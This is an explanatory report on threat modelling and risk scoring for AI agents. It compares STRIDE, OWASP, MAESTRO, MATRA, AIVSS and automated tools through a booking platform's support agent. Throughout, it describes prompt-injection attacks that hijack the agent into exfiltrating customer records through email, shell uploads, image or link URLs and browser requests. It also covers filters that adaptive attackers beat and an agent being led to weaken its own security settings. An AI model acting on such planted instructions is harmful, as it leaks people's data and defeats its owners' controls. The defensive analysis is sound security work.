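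In January 2026 NIST asked the public for information about securing agents, and in February it launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative. A related NIST project covers how agents identify themselves and obtain authorisation, and most of the failures in BodySnatcher involved one or the other. In 2025 NIST also proposed "overlays", which are sets of controls selected from its security catalogue, for single agents and for multi-agent systems. Once a team has a threat model, overlays help it answer "What are we going to do about it?" NIST also publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which is one of the six documents that OWASP refers its readers to.

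### One leaked record in three frameworks

Suppose the booking platform has an agent that answers support emails. It reads the mailbox, looks up bookings and sends replies. Its database account can read every customer's record. It works alone, keeps no memory between sessions and needs no approval. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, and the agent replies with another customer's record.

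#### STRIDE

The analyst draws one external entity (people outside the company who send and receive email), one process (the agent), two data stores (the mailbox and the customer database) and four data flows. The flows carry email into the mailbox, messages to the agent, records to the agent and replies to people outside the company. Under Hernan and colleagues' scheme, this diagram gives 2 + 6 + 6 + 12 = 26 element-threat pairs.

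As with EchoLeak, information disclosure and elevation of privilege describe parts of the attack. The external entity is open to spoofing, so the analyst also has to consider a sender who pretends to be a customer. The diagram helps most here because it shows the agent between the attacker and the customer database. But an analyst who checks the 26 pairs separately may still approve every part and miss the path from the attacker through the agent to the database.

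#### OWASP

The analyst answers "yes" to the questions about choosing steps, using tools and relying on authentication, and "no" to those about memory, people and other agents. That leaves 10 of the 17 threats. In one T2 scenario, which is nearly identical to this attack, someone manipulates a customer service agent into extracting records and emailing them out. T6 covers the planted instruction that starts the attack, and T3 covers an account that can read more than it should. In the Top 10, the same steps are ASI01, ASI02 and ASI03.

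OWASP, unlike STRIDE, describes how an email can redirect an agent, which then misuses tools it is permitted to use. Its playbook for tools suggests looking for combinations of calls that get round a policy. Such combinations are a better target for a monitor than the lookup or the reply alone. The analyst still has to find out that this agent's database account covers all customers and that its email tool accepts any recipient.

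#### MAESTRO

The email enters through the business application in layer 7, the model in layer 1 follows the instructions in it, and the record comes from layer 2. The analyst can describe the result as goal manipulation, tool misuse and data exfiltration, along with the cross-layer category of data leakage.

So far this mostly repeats OWASP's list, but the remaining layers add something new. In layer 4, the analyst has to check which outside addresses the agent's server can contact. In layer 5, the agent's logs may now contain the stolen record, where staff or a monitoring company can read it. A STRIDE analyst could have found this too, but only after drawing the logs as a data store. In layer 6, the company may use an AI filter to screen incoming email, and the attacker could learn to get past it.

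#### From the threat to a rule

An analyst who used all three would have identified an attack path, given each step a recognised name and found a copy of the data that nobody had considered. They would still need a specific defence, which depends on who may read which record. Ordinary code could restrict this agent to looking up bookings under the sender's address and replying to the address stored with the booking. If someone forged the sender's address, the reply would then go to the real customer. The code would also have to remove web addresses from replies to block the image route that EchoLeak used.

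## How are threats turned into ranked risks?

A threat model usually contains more threats than a team can deal with at once. To decide which to tackle first, the team estimates how likely each harmful outcome is and how much damage it would do. Van hamme and colleagues designed MATRA for this purpose, adapting NIST's general 2012 guide to risk assessment. As a worked example, they apply it to the booking developer's OpenClaw agent in four stages: system analysis, impact assessment, attack trees and scoring.

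### What the agent can reach and what its owner could lose

In the first stage, the analyst collects the design documents, code and settings, and draws a data-flow diagram. The agent has access to a shell, browser, email and database, has a long-term memory, and takes the developer's instructions through the messaging app Telegram. A file in its workspace holds the database password and the keys to other services. OpenClaw can run the shell in a sandbox, but doesn't by default.

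The analyst lists seven assets from the diagram: credentials, messaging accounts, workspace files, memory, the agent application, the database and the platform's customers. Customers count as an asset because an attacker could use the agent to send them fraudulent messages from an address they trust.

The analyst then selects threat sources that have both a motive and a way in. Here they are a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and accidents. For each asset, the owner rates the damage from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability:

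- **Low:** the disruption or loss is limited, and recovery is quick.
- **Moderate:** the disruption or loss is noticeable, and recovery takes effort and extra resources.
- **High:** the disruption or loss is major, and recovery is slow or impossible.

This produced nine impact scenarios, such as "customer PII [personal data] and booking records exfiltrated". Eight have a High impact, and only the poisoning of the agent's memory is Moderate. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on likelihood.

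### From an outcome to the routes that lead to it

Each scenario becomes the top of an attack tree. To succeed in the customer-data scenario, the attacker must achieve two objectives, manipulating the model and getting the data out of the system. The analyst searches catalogues such as OWASP's and ATLAS for techniques that could achieve each objective, then uses the diagram to find the routes, or "vectors", by which each technique could work in this deployment.

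The malicious customer attacks by sending a support email with instructions hidden in an attachment. The data can then leave through an upload with the shell command `curl`, an email, an image address in the agent's Telegram reply, or an ordinary link in that reply. Telegram loads the image automatically, but the link works only if the developer clicks it.

### The scoring tables

The analyst gives each route two ratings. Capability fit compares the attacker's skill with the skill the route requires.

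| Attacker's capability | Route needs low skill | Route needs moderate skill | Route needs high skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | High |
| Moderate | High | High | Moderate |
| Low | High | Moderate | Low |

Residual success likelihood is the chance that the route works despite the existing controls. A route with no controls is rated High. A second table combines the two ratings into the route's likelihood.

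| Capability fit | Residual likelihood Low | Residual likelihood Moderate | Residual likelihood High |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Moderate | High | High |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |

Accidents have no attacker, so the analyst replaces capability fit with an estimate of how often the model makes such a mistake. The result cannot be higher than that estimate.

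To get from routes to a whole scenario, the analyst takes the highest likelihood among the routes to each objective, because an attacker will choose the easiest. The analyst then takes the lowest of those results, because every objective has to succeed. If Lᵢⱼ is the likelihood of route i to objective j, then

scenario likelihood = minⱼ (maxᵢ Lᵢⱼ).

The last table combines this likelihood with the impact.

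| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 (Moderate) | 6 (High) | 9 (Very High) |
| Moderate | 2 (Low) | 4 (Moderate) | 6 (High) |
| Low | 1 (Very Low) | 2 (Low) | 3 (Moderate) |

### Scoring the theft of customer data

The table shows how likely each route out is to succeed under three sets of controls. The last column adds two controls to the sandbox: an allow-list of email recipients, and code that removes or rewrites data-carrying web addresses in the agent's replies.

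| Route out | Default | Sandbox without network access | Sandbox, email allow-list and cleaned replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload by shell command | High | Low | Low |
| Email | High | High | Low |
| Image address in Telegram | High | High | Low |
| Link in Telegram | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

By default, the easiest route out and manipulating the model both have a High likelihood, so the scenario's likelihood is High. With a High impact, the risk score is 9.

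The sandbox blocks the upload but not the email or the image, so the easiest route out is still High and the risk stays at 9. With the other two controls, every route out is Low. The lower of High (manipulation) and Low (getting the data out) is Low, so the risk falls to 3.

Manipulation stays High in all three cases because the agent must read email from customers, and none of the three controls stops hostile text from reaching the model. Since filters cannot eliminate injection, Van hamme and colleagues put more weight on limiting what a manipulated agent can do.

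Under the composition rule, a team could install an injection filter, rate manipulation Low based on the supplier's figures, and bring the risk score down to 3 with every route out still open. Adaptive attackers have often beaten such filters, so the team would need strong evidence for that rating.

The case study also scores the ruinous database query and the mistaken update of the bookings. The sandbox does not help with either.

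| Scenario | Default | With the sandbox | Control that lowers the risk | Risk with that control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of customer data | 9 | 9 | Email allow-list and cleaned replies | 3 |
| Ruinous query | 9 | 9 | Limits on query time, query cost and connections | 3 |
| Mistaken update | 6 | 6 | Read-only database account | 3 |

### How much the scores depend on judgement

These scores are expert ratings of an imagined deployment, not the results of test attacks. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that three broad levels limit the effect of personal judgement, that anyone can audit the rating of each node, and that results from attack tests or operating logs could improve the ratings later. An audit of the published case raises questions about several ratings.

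The first is the email allow-list. The attacker is a customer, and the agent exists partly to answer customers. A list that includes all customers still lets the agent send the stolen records to the attacker, while a list that leaves them out stops it from replying to support emails. The code therefore also has to check whose records are in the message.

The browser is another gap because, like the email tool, it runs outside the sandbox. Neither of the added controls would stop the agent from sending customer records to an attacker in the URL of a page it opens, the method ShadowLeak used. An owner should add that route to the tree before accepting a score of 3.

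The risk score of 3 also depends on how much skill the theft requires. The malicious customer's capability is Low. In the tables, a route with a Low residual likelihood stays Low only if the capability fit is Moderate or worse, so for the risk to be 3, getting the data out must require at least moderate skill. Yet the paper also says that the attack takes no technical sophistication beyond writing a convincing message that contains instructions. If the analyst rated the required skill Low, the fit would be High, the likelihood Moderate and the risk 6.

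The mistaken update's impact rating has a similar problem. The owner rated accidental damage to the database Moderate and deliberate damage High, but MATRA gives a scenario the highest rating from any threat source. With the Moderate rating, the default risk would be 4 instead of 6, and the read-only account would reduce it to 2.

The control advice still holds, because closing only one of several routes out achieves little under any of these ratings. But a difference between 3 and 6 can come from one disputable judgement, so an owner should not use the scores to settle a close call between two scenarios.

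### Several routes and linked steps

The rule takes the highest likelihood among several routes, so it doesn't account for how many there are. If three independent routes each have a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, but the rule still gives 30%. Van hamme and colleagues concede that their rule may underestimate the risk when several moderate routes interact.

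Taking the lowest likelihood across objectives can overstate the chance that the whole attack succeeds. If two steps each have a 50% chance and are independent, both succeed 25% of the time, while the minimum is 50%. The minimum is accurate only if the steps tend to succeed together. That is plausible for the customer-data scenario, since one hidden message contains the instructions both to look up the records and to send them, in a single turn.

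Van hamme and colleagues partly address this problem with a second view of the results, in which the analyst considers the full attack surface, meaning the total exposure across all feasible routes, as well as the easiest path. This view reflects the sandbox's removal of one of the four routes out, although the score stays at 9. The researchers describe the view in words but give no formula for adding up the routes, and they leave a more formal way of combining uncertain steps to future work.

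Scenarios can also affect one another. In one of the nine, an attacker gets the agent to weaken its own security settings. If the agent can change the email allow-list, an attacker could remove it first and then steal the data, and the score of 3 would no longer hold. The owner should keep such controls where the agent cannot edit them.

MATRA is also limited to the techniques an analyst knows or can find in a catalogue, although Van hamme and colleagues point out that the tree makes it easy to see which scenarios a newly discovered technique affects. They have applied the method only to a single agent. MATRA does not cover privacy problems that involve no theft, for which they suggest LINDDUN.

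### Schneider's adversary stories

Schneider also uses attack trees but starts with the agents instead of the assets. The analyst traces realistic attacks through the five zones, builds trees for the most serious ones, labels each step with OWASP's codes and chooses controls. The analyst then tries to defeat those controls and checks each type of session for the lethal trifecta.

Schneider finds the goal at the top of a tree harder to write than the branches, because a vague goal such as "attacker compromises the agent" leads to vague steps. He suggests treating every agent as a "persona non grata", an unwanted user whom the team describes as carefully as a wanted one. The idea comes from the software researcher Jane Cleland-Huang. The team records the agent's reach and privileges, and how it could do harm by going rogue or by being hijacked against its own user. Schneider says teams tend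 to forget the hijacked agent.

Each goal then takes the form "As a <persona>, I want to <goal>, so that <impact>." For the booking platform, one goal might be "As a hijacked support agent, I want to email customers' records to a stranger, so that the stranger can defraud the customers." The last clause states the impact, which the team needs for scoring.

In one of Schneider's attack trees, an attacker wants to steal a developer's credentials. The attack succeeds only if the developer installs a malicious MCP server, instructions reach the agent, the agent can access the credentials, and there is a way to send the data out. The instructions can arrive in the tool's original description or in a later change to it.

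The analyst can now switch controls on and off to see what each one blocks, and can rank them without numerical scores. Pinning the description blocks only the later change, while keeping the credentials out of reach blocks the whole attack. Schneider ranks controls by how many paths they weaken relative to the effort involved, and recommends at least two independent controls for every high-priority step.

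For teams that want numbers, Schneider suggests giving each control a bypass rate. In his conference slides, an injection classifier blocks about 85% of attacks and a "goal-lock" guardrail blocks about 70%. In another example, removing a network allow-list makes data theft eight times as likely. The slides give no source for these figures, so they are best read as illustrations of the arithmetic.

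The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the classifier misses 15% of attacks, the goal-lock misses 30%, and the two fail independently, then 0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5% of attacks get past both. If every text that fools the classifier also fools the goal-lock, 15% get past both. If the classifier misses 90%, as several classifiers did against Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attackers, 27% get past both even when the failures are independent.

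Percentages have an advantage over MATRA's three levels because they can show that a control halves a risk. But they work less well for fixed rules than for filters. Once an attacker knows about a gap in a rule, like the one in EchoLeak's list of approved domains, the rule blocks no attacks through that gap, whatever its average block rate was.

Schneider also matches controls to AIUC-1, a standard under which auditors certify AI agents, but the match is incomplete. The July 2026 edition makes pinning tool descriptions optional and doesn't require a kill switch that stops a compromised agent. Schneider advises teams to record the attack path beside each such control, so that nobody later removes the control because the standard doesn't require it. He sells assessments based on this procedure.

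### OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System

Security teams already rank software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each flaw's severity from 0 to 10. CVSS can understate dangers in an agent's instructions. *SkillVetBench* (2026) examined "skills", add-on packages for agents, and reported CVSS scores of only 1.84 for a case of data exposure and 2.30 for a supply-chain problem. Its own agent-specific ratings marked both as suspicious.

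OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) keeps the CVSS score and adds to it according to what the agent can do. Version 0.8 is dated 19 March (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*) and was still current in July (Westcott, 2026, *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks*).

The assessor first calculates a CVSS score, B, using version 4.0 of that system. The assessor then rates ten characteristics of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1:

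- freedom to act without human approval;
- the power of its tools;
- control through natural language;
- use of information about its surroundings;
- variation in its behaviour;
- difficulty of tracing its decisions;
- memory;
- ability to change identity or role;
- interaction with other agents;
- ability to modify itself.

For memory, for example, an agent scores 0 if it keeps none, 0.5 if it remembers only the current session and 1 if its memory lasts across sessions. With F as the sum of the ten ratings, the formulas are:

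uplift = (10 − B) × (F / 10) × T

AIVSS = (B + uplift) × M

T is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1 with weak or no mitigation, 0.83 with partial mitigation and 0.67 with strong mitigation.

In one of OWASP's examples, a disgruntled employee poisons the documents that a public-relations agent retrieves, and the agent leaks internal data. With B = 5.8 and F = 7.5, the uplift is 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.06, and the final score rounds to 8.9. The table compares this example with four others, all without mitigation.

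| Example | CVSS score | Sum of the ten ratings | AIVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent with code tools infects internal systems | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| A deepfake agent extorts a chief executive | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| One message makes other agents crash | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Poisoned documents cause a leak | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Agents fail to keep proper logs | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

The uplift adds part of the difference between the CVSS score and 10, so it brings the scores closer together. The logging flaw is 4.1 points below the infected systems before the uplift and 1.6 points below after it. The uplift also moves the crash above the extortion, but both are Critical (9.0 or above), and OWASP tells users to treat scores in the same severity band as equal. OWASP also warns against averaging scores, because a rise from 5 to 6 does not represent the same increase in harm as a rise from 9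 to 10.

This step also depends on expert judgement. OWASP gives the public-relations agent the full mark for self-modification because the agent retrieves poisoned documents, although under the rubric only agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code, qualify for that mark. Changing the mark to 0 would lower the score from 8.9 to 8.4 but keep the flaw in the High band, which is a good reason to use the bands and ignore the decimals.

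#### Differences between versions

AIVSS scores from version 0.5 are not comparable with those from version 0.8. Aviv and colleagues used version 0.5 to score the threats to Google's payments protocol. That version averaged the CVSS score with the agent's score, so an agent with few risky characteristics lowered the result. In one of their calculations, a CVSS score of 8.9 became 6.3. In version 0.8, the same flaw would score at least 8.9 before mitigation. With the same inputs and no mitigation, version 0.8 never gives a lower score than version 0.5, so rescoring could add threats to the eight that the team rated high but would not remove any.

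The CVSS score is a floor, as OWASP describes it, only until the assessor applies the mitigation factor. Strong mitigation lowers the infected-systems example from 9.9 to 6.6, below its CVSS score of 9.4. Mitigation can reduce a score by at most a third. OWASP chose this limit by consensus, reasoning that nobody can fully anticipate an agent's behaviour, and calls it provisional.

#### Flaws and outcomes

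AIVSS scores a flaw, while MATRA scores an outcome for a particular owner. An AIVSS assessor rates how powerful the agent's tools are, but not how much losing this customer database would harm this business. AIVSS is therefore better for comparing flaws across many products than for deciding what the booking developer should fix first. CVSS also describes attacks, with ratings for factors such as the access an attacker needs, so it is a poor starting point for the mistaken update, which had no attacker.

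When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP advises owners to restrict the agent before patching the flaw. Its example is a flaw whose score rises from 2.1 to 7.1. The owner might remove a tool, shorten the agent's memory or require more approvals. Van hamme and colleagues similarly recommend limiting what a manipulated agent can do.

Westcott doubts that most organisations can use AIVSS yet. He works for Spektion, a company that sells a different way of finding risky software. He says AIVSS requires a published vulnerability with a CVSS score, but this overstates the difficulty, because both OWASP's assessors and Aviv and colleagues calculated CVSS scores for their own scenarios. His objection about upkeep is stronger. OWASP wants a new assessment whenever a change may alter the risk, and Westcott counted 555 releases of OpenAI's Codex between January and mid-July 2026. If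 only 3% of those releases had required a new assessment, an organisation would have had to rescore a single flaw more than 15 times.

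## How well do the methods find threats?

A ranking of threats includes only those that someone has found, so even a careful ranking can omit an important attack. Researchers judge a threat-modelling method by its recall, the share of real threats that it finds, and its precision, the share of its reported threats that are real. To measure recall, they need a complete list of the real threats, which nobody has for a working system. Many studies therefore measure something easier, such as how many categories of threat a method covers.

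### Three methods at one company

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three methods to the small company's system that turns customers' emails into market reports. The system's diagram has 46 elements, and the system reads emails and PDF attachments from outside the company. The researchers searched the academic literature in June 2025, screened 337 papers and chose three methods, all from 2024:

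- the AI-as-a-Service framework, which lists STRIDE threats for groups of assets such as data and models;
- ADMIn, which lists attacks on datasets, models and inputs;
- ThreatFinderAI, a software tool that adds AI assets such as prompts to the diagram and draws on catalogues including ATLAS.

They analysed the four processes that use generative AI, along with the data going in and out, and compared the results with OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications.

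| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | – | Found | Found |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Found | Found | Found |
| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Unbounded consumption (running up cost or load) | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | – | – | – |
| Improper output handling | – | – | – |
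| Excessive agency (more power than the task needs) | – | – | – |
| System prompt leakage | – | – | – |
| Misinformation | – | – | – |

The tenth category, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, did not apply to this system, so the methods covered three or four of the nine relevant categories. The categories they missed include some of the most important problems for agents, such as improper output handling (EchoLeak's image address) and excessive agency (an HR assistant that can redirect everyone's pay).

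The AI-as-a-Service framework's failure to identify prompt injection seems serious for a system that reads strangers' email, but differences in terminology may partly explain it. The framework lists "evasion" attacks, which manipulate inputs to change a model's behaviour, but Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues credited a category only when the match was clear. The analysis covered only four processes, so it may also have missed problems in the rest of the system.

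Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods on seven points, including effort and usefulness. ThreatFinderAI, the only method with its own software, scored highest on all seven. Every method got its lowest ratings for finding threats that involve people's behaviour. One participant said "we wouldn't have caught that on our own" about data leaking through cloud services.

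The team had read a report of the results but had not applied the methods, so its effort ratings are guesses. The study is a useful warning about older methods, but it does not test the newer frameworks for agents. Its search accepted only established academic venues, which would have excluded MAESTRO, and OWASP published version 1.1 of its agent guide six months later.

### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

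Nguyen and colleagues covered the newer frameworks, but they scored the frameworks' documents without having anyone use the frameworks. They scored each of 16 frameworks on each of 193 threats to multi-agent systems: 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 for a direct and specific defence. A framework's coverage is the share of threats on which it scored at least 2. The table shows the top four frameworks and the lowest.

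| Framework | Coverage | Share with a direct defence |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| US Defense Department's generative AI toolkit | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA and SHIELD | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |
| US Defense Innovation Unit's responsible AI guidelines | 6.2% | 0% |

Most of the leading frameworks' coverage is indirect. Across all 16 frameworks, average coverage was weakest for non-determinism (1.23), meaning that an agent can behave differently each time, and data leakage (1.34). It was strongest for memory poisoning (1.58).

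The paper's abstract also says that no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category. This cannot be true if OWASP covers 65.3% of all the threats, because the overall figure is a weighted average of the nine category figures, so at least one of them must be 65.3% or higher. The category scores also contradict the claim. OWASP averages 2.16 on the 19 threats to identity and provenance, a total of 41 points. If only 10 of those threats scored 2 or 3, the total could be at most 39, so at least 11 must do so, which is a majority.

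The abstract seems to misstate a different result, about averages across all 16 frameworks. Nguyen and colleagues treat an average of 1.6 as the point at which most frameworks give meaningful guidance, and no category reaches it. This is compatible with the 65.3% figure, because one framework can cover a category well while most others neglect it.

The value of the percentages depends on the list of threats. Nguyen and colleagues gave a generative AI model an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems, and it proposed about 1,700 threats. One certified professional did the initial review, and the researchers grouped the material into the 193 items. Their prompts required the model to explain why each threat differed from those facing a single system, which encourages a model to find a difference even if it doesn't matter.

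Some results seem to be products of this process. Every framework got the minimum score on five items. Three of these concern planning algorithms that an ordinary office assistant does not need, and another is a catch-all entry called "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", which no framework could be expected to address. The list also has 34 items on non-determinism and only 7 on injection. Perfect guidance on injection would therefore add at most 3.6 percentage points to a framework's coverage, although most reported attacks on agents begin with injection.

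Nguyen and colleagues describe their items as plausible attacks, not confirmed vulnerabilities. Baek and colleagues also distinguish documenting a threat from demonstrating it on an agent. They kept 22 studies that had tried a concrete attack, described it adequately and released materials for repeating it. The ranking of frameworks is therefore a reasonable guide to which document to read first, but weak evidence of how many real threats a team would find with each framework.

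### Experiments on STRIDE and diagrams

Researchers have tested how people use STRIDE, mostly on conventional software. According to Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, a 2015 study by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen found the method relatively time-consuming and prone to missed threats. The missed threats matter because STRIDE is mainly meant to help analysts overlook less by working through every element.

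Analysts can also apply STRIDE to each interaction, or exchange between parts of the diagram, which brings the method a little closer to following a path. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), student teams each used one of the two variants to analyse a home-monitoring system. According to *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), the teams that worked by interaction did better, but the differences in productivity and precision were not significant. The replication did not count missed threats, so it cannot show whether working by interaction helps people find more of the threats present.

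A reviewer who receives a finished threat model must judge whether the threats are real and whether any are missing. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* set out a plan for testing whether diagrams and AI-generated advice help with this, and noted that earlier experiments had not studied it. Mbaka and colleagues reported results on diagrams in 2025. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues summarise these results as showing that written descriptions of the system and the threats were sometimes more useful than the diagram for judging whether an analysis was complete.

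That result is plausible for agents too, because an arrow into the README agent does not show that the model may follow instructions in the file. The result supports adding written notes to a diagram rather than abandoning it.

### Tools that generate threats from descriptions

Automated tools are easier to test than people because researchers can run them repeatedly on the same system. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) got round the lack of a complete list of flaws by using two applications deliberately built with known ones. The test covered 7 flaws in AzureGoat, a cloud application, and 63 in VulnBank, an online bank, including 10 in its AI customer-support feature.

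The researchers compared their own tool, ThreMoLIA, with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool. ThreMoLIA uses GPT-5 and several threat catalogues, while Microsoft's tool applies STRIDE rules to a diagram. An expert counted a flaw as found if at least one reported threat described the flaw or the condition that made it exploitable.

| Tool and input | Flaws found in AzureGoat (of 7) | Flaws found in VulnBank (of 63) |
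|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 4 | 35 |
| ThreMoLIA, without extra documentation | 7 | 46 |
| ThreMoLIA, with some project documentation | – | 54 |
| ThreMoLIA, with more documentation | – | 52 |
| ThreMoLIA, previous two results combined | – | 58 |

Adamov and colleagues report a total of 65 out of 70 for ThreMoLIA and 39 out of 70 for Microsoft's tool. The 65 uses the best VulnBank result, which combines two sets of output and draws on documents that Microsoft's tool did not have. The comparison is fairer without the extra documents, and ThreMoLIA still leads clearly, with 53 (76%) to 39 (56%).

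Microsoft's tool missed all 10 flaws in the AI feature, while ThreMoLIA's best runs found all of them. ThreMoLIA's catalogues include OWASP's list for language models, so the result is good evidence that giving a tool knowledge of AI attacks helps it find threats. It provides little evidence on how to divide a system into parts, because both tools started from the same kind of diagram.

The test does not measure precision, so a tool that reported every conceivable threat would get a perfect score, though Adamov and colleagues rightly argue that a threat with no matching flaw may still be valid. GPT-5 may also have seen these public applications in training. The researchers renamed the applications to reduce this risk, but a model could still recognise the design.

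*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti et al., 2025) compared 56 threat models from six LLM-based tools with the work of novices and experts on two systems that use biometric log-ins. The tools performed poorly relative to people, especially on the threats that experts had found. Prompt wording affected the results about as much as the choice of model did.

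The two studies' results may be compatible. A list of planted flaws contains many well-known types, which a model with a good catalogue can list, whereas an expert's list is more likely to include threats specific to one system. The human lists may also be incomplete, and Mollaeefar and colleagues used software to match threats by meaning, which can fail to match two descriptions of the same attack. Neither study tested a system built around an agent with tools, and newer models may do better.

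*ASTRIDE* is aimed at agents. Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025) trained the platform's image-reading models on about 1,200 computer-generated examples. Before this training, one model flagged only prompt injection in a sample diagram; afterwards, it also flagged a poisoned context and unsafe tool calls.

Bandara and colleagues call the platform accurate, but they report example outputs and training curves instead of precision or recall. The error on unseen diagrams was up to three times the error on the training examples. They acknowledge this as a sign of overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. A model trained this way might learn to put "context poisoning" beside any box labelled "memory", whether or not an outsider could write to that memory.

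### Tools that read the code

A diagram can be out of date or wrong, so some tools analyse the program itself. According to the Cloud Security Alliance article on TITO, one of these tools, a scan of an agent with five tools took about three seconds and listed 24 assets, 169 data flows and 9 threats. TITO can also compare two versions of a program and report only the threats a change introduces, which would help a team keep its threat model current.

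The article, by TITO's developers, gives no count of false or missed threats. It reports that every agent with tool access had critical findings. That may well be true, but a warning that appears for every agent does not help an owner decide which agent to fix first. For one moderately complex agent, TITO produced 204 recommendations. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes another approach, in which several LLM agents generate attack trees and software matches the steps to a catalogue of known techniques.

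The strongest measurements come from Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *ACaM*, a study from November. ACaM looks for paths across tools that may each seem harmless. In the paper's example, a news tool stores its access key in memory that other tools share, and a second tool sends everything in that memory to a server that holds users' preferences. Neither tool's description mentions that the key leaves the system. ACaM finds the path as follows:

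1. Ordinary code reads the program without running it and draws a graph of the tools, the model and the channels between them, such as files, shared memory and network requests.
2. It labels the data in each channel as public, internal or secret.
3. It fills in a list of properties for each tool, such as whether the tool reads secrets or contacts outside servers. A language model answers only the questions that depend on what the code means, and cannot overrule a fact that the code analysis has established.
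4. It passes the results from tool to tool until nothing changes, then searches the graph for dangerous paths, such as one from a secret to an outside server.

Santra and colleagues labelled the properties of 24 agents by hand. Ten were real agents from public code, and 14 were altered versions in which the researchers had hidden one or two leaks. ACaM identified the properties with a macro-F1 of 98.3%. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R), and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes so that common classes do not dominate.

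The researchers scored each method on seven facts about the path of each hidden leak, including the secret involved, the order of the calls and where the data leaves. ACaM averaged 0.980, compared with 0.903 for the best method that used only a language model and 0.342 for the best conventional code analysis. Partly correct paths also earn credit, so these scores are not the share of leaks found. ACaM's small lead over a language model alone suggests that current models can already trace many such paths when they have the code.

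The researchers also ran ACaM on 43 unmodified agents. They confirmed by hand 123 paths in the code that led to code execution or exposed credentials, and built working attacks for ten findings. A separate AI agent confirmed about 1,800 further paths of medium to high impact, roughly 42 per agent, which is a lot for an owner to review. Nobody knows how many paths ACaM missed in these agents, because no complete list of their paths exists.

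ACaM needs the source code, which must currently be in Python, so it cannot examine a remote MCP server run by someone else. It also cannot determine what an owner considers wrong. It could show that the booking agent can change records, but not that the developer wanted to cancel only the unpaid bookings.

### The comparison nobody in these studies made

None of these studies compares people who divide an agent by behaviour with people who review its diagram. ACaM comes closest because it traces data and capabilities across tools, but it was compared only with other programs. MATRA's case study had no comparison group, and Schneider's review of four components was hypothetical and involved no actual reviewers. Behavioural analysis may plausibly find attacks like EchoLeak more reliably than diagram review, but these studies did not test that.

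A controlled experiment could show how well the methods find threats. Researchers would randomly assign practising developers and security analysts to four groups, give them the same agents, documents and total time, and add one aid at a time.

| Group | What the reviewers use | What a comparison with the row above tests |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram | A data-flow diagram and STRIDE, one element at a time | – |
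| Diagram and list | The same, plus OWASP's list of threats to agents | Knowledge of attacks on agents |
| Diagram, list and paths | The same, plus an instruction to follow text and permissions from part to part | Looking at sequences |
| Diagram, list, paths and record | The same, plus a four-entry record for each behavioural part, like the one for Copilot | Dividing the agent by behaviour |

Without the middle groups, a win for the behavioural record could simply mean that its users had read about prompt injection.

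The researchers would plant flaws in several working agents and carry out each attack first to make sure it succeeds. Some flaws should span several components, as in EchoLeak. Others, such as a missing access check, should sit in one component, because a behavioural review might neglect those. A few should involve no attacker. Each agent also needs a version without the planted flaws, to show how often reviewers raise false alarms. Assessors would score each report without knowing which group wrote it, and would test any unexpected threat before calling it false.

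Such a study needs far more people than the company's seven. Suppose 50% of reviewers in one group find a particular path and 70% in another group do. The researchers would need about 93 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Having each reviewer assess several agents would reduce this number, but not in proportion to the number of agents, because someone who finds one path is more likely to find another.

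If the last group found more of the attacks that cross several parts than the group above it, without missing more of the other flaws, the behavioural record would be worth the time it takes. If the two groups did equally well, a diagram, a good list and the habit of following paths would be enough. Santra and colleagues' 14 altered agents could supply some of the test cases, but their leaks are visible only in the code, so the reviewers would need the code or a description of what each tool really does.
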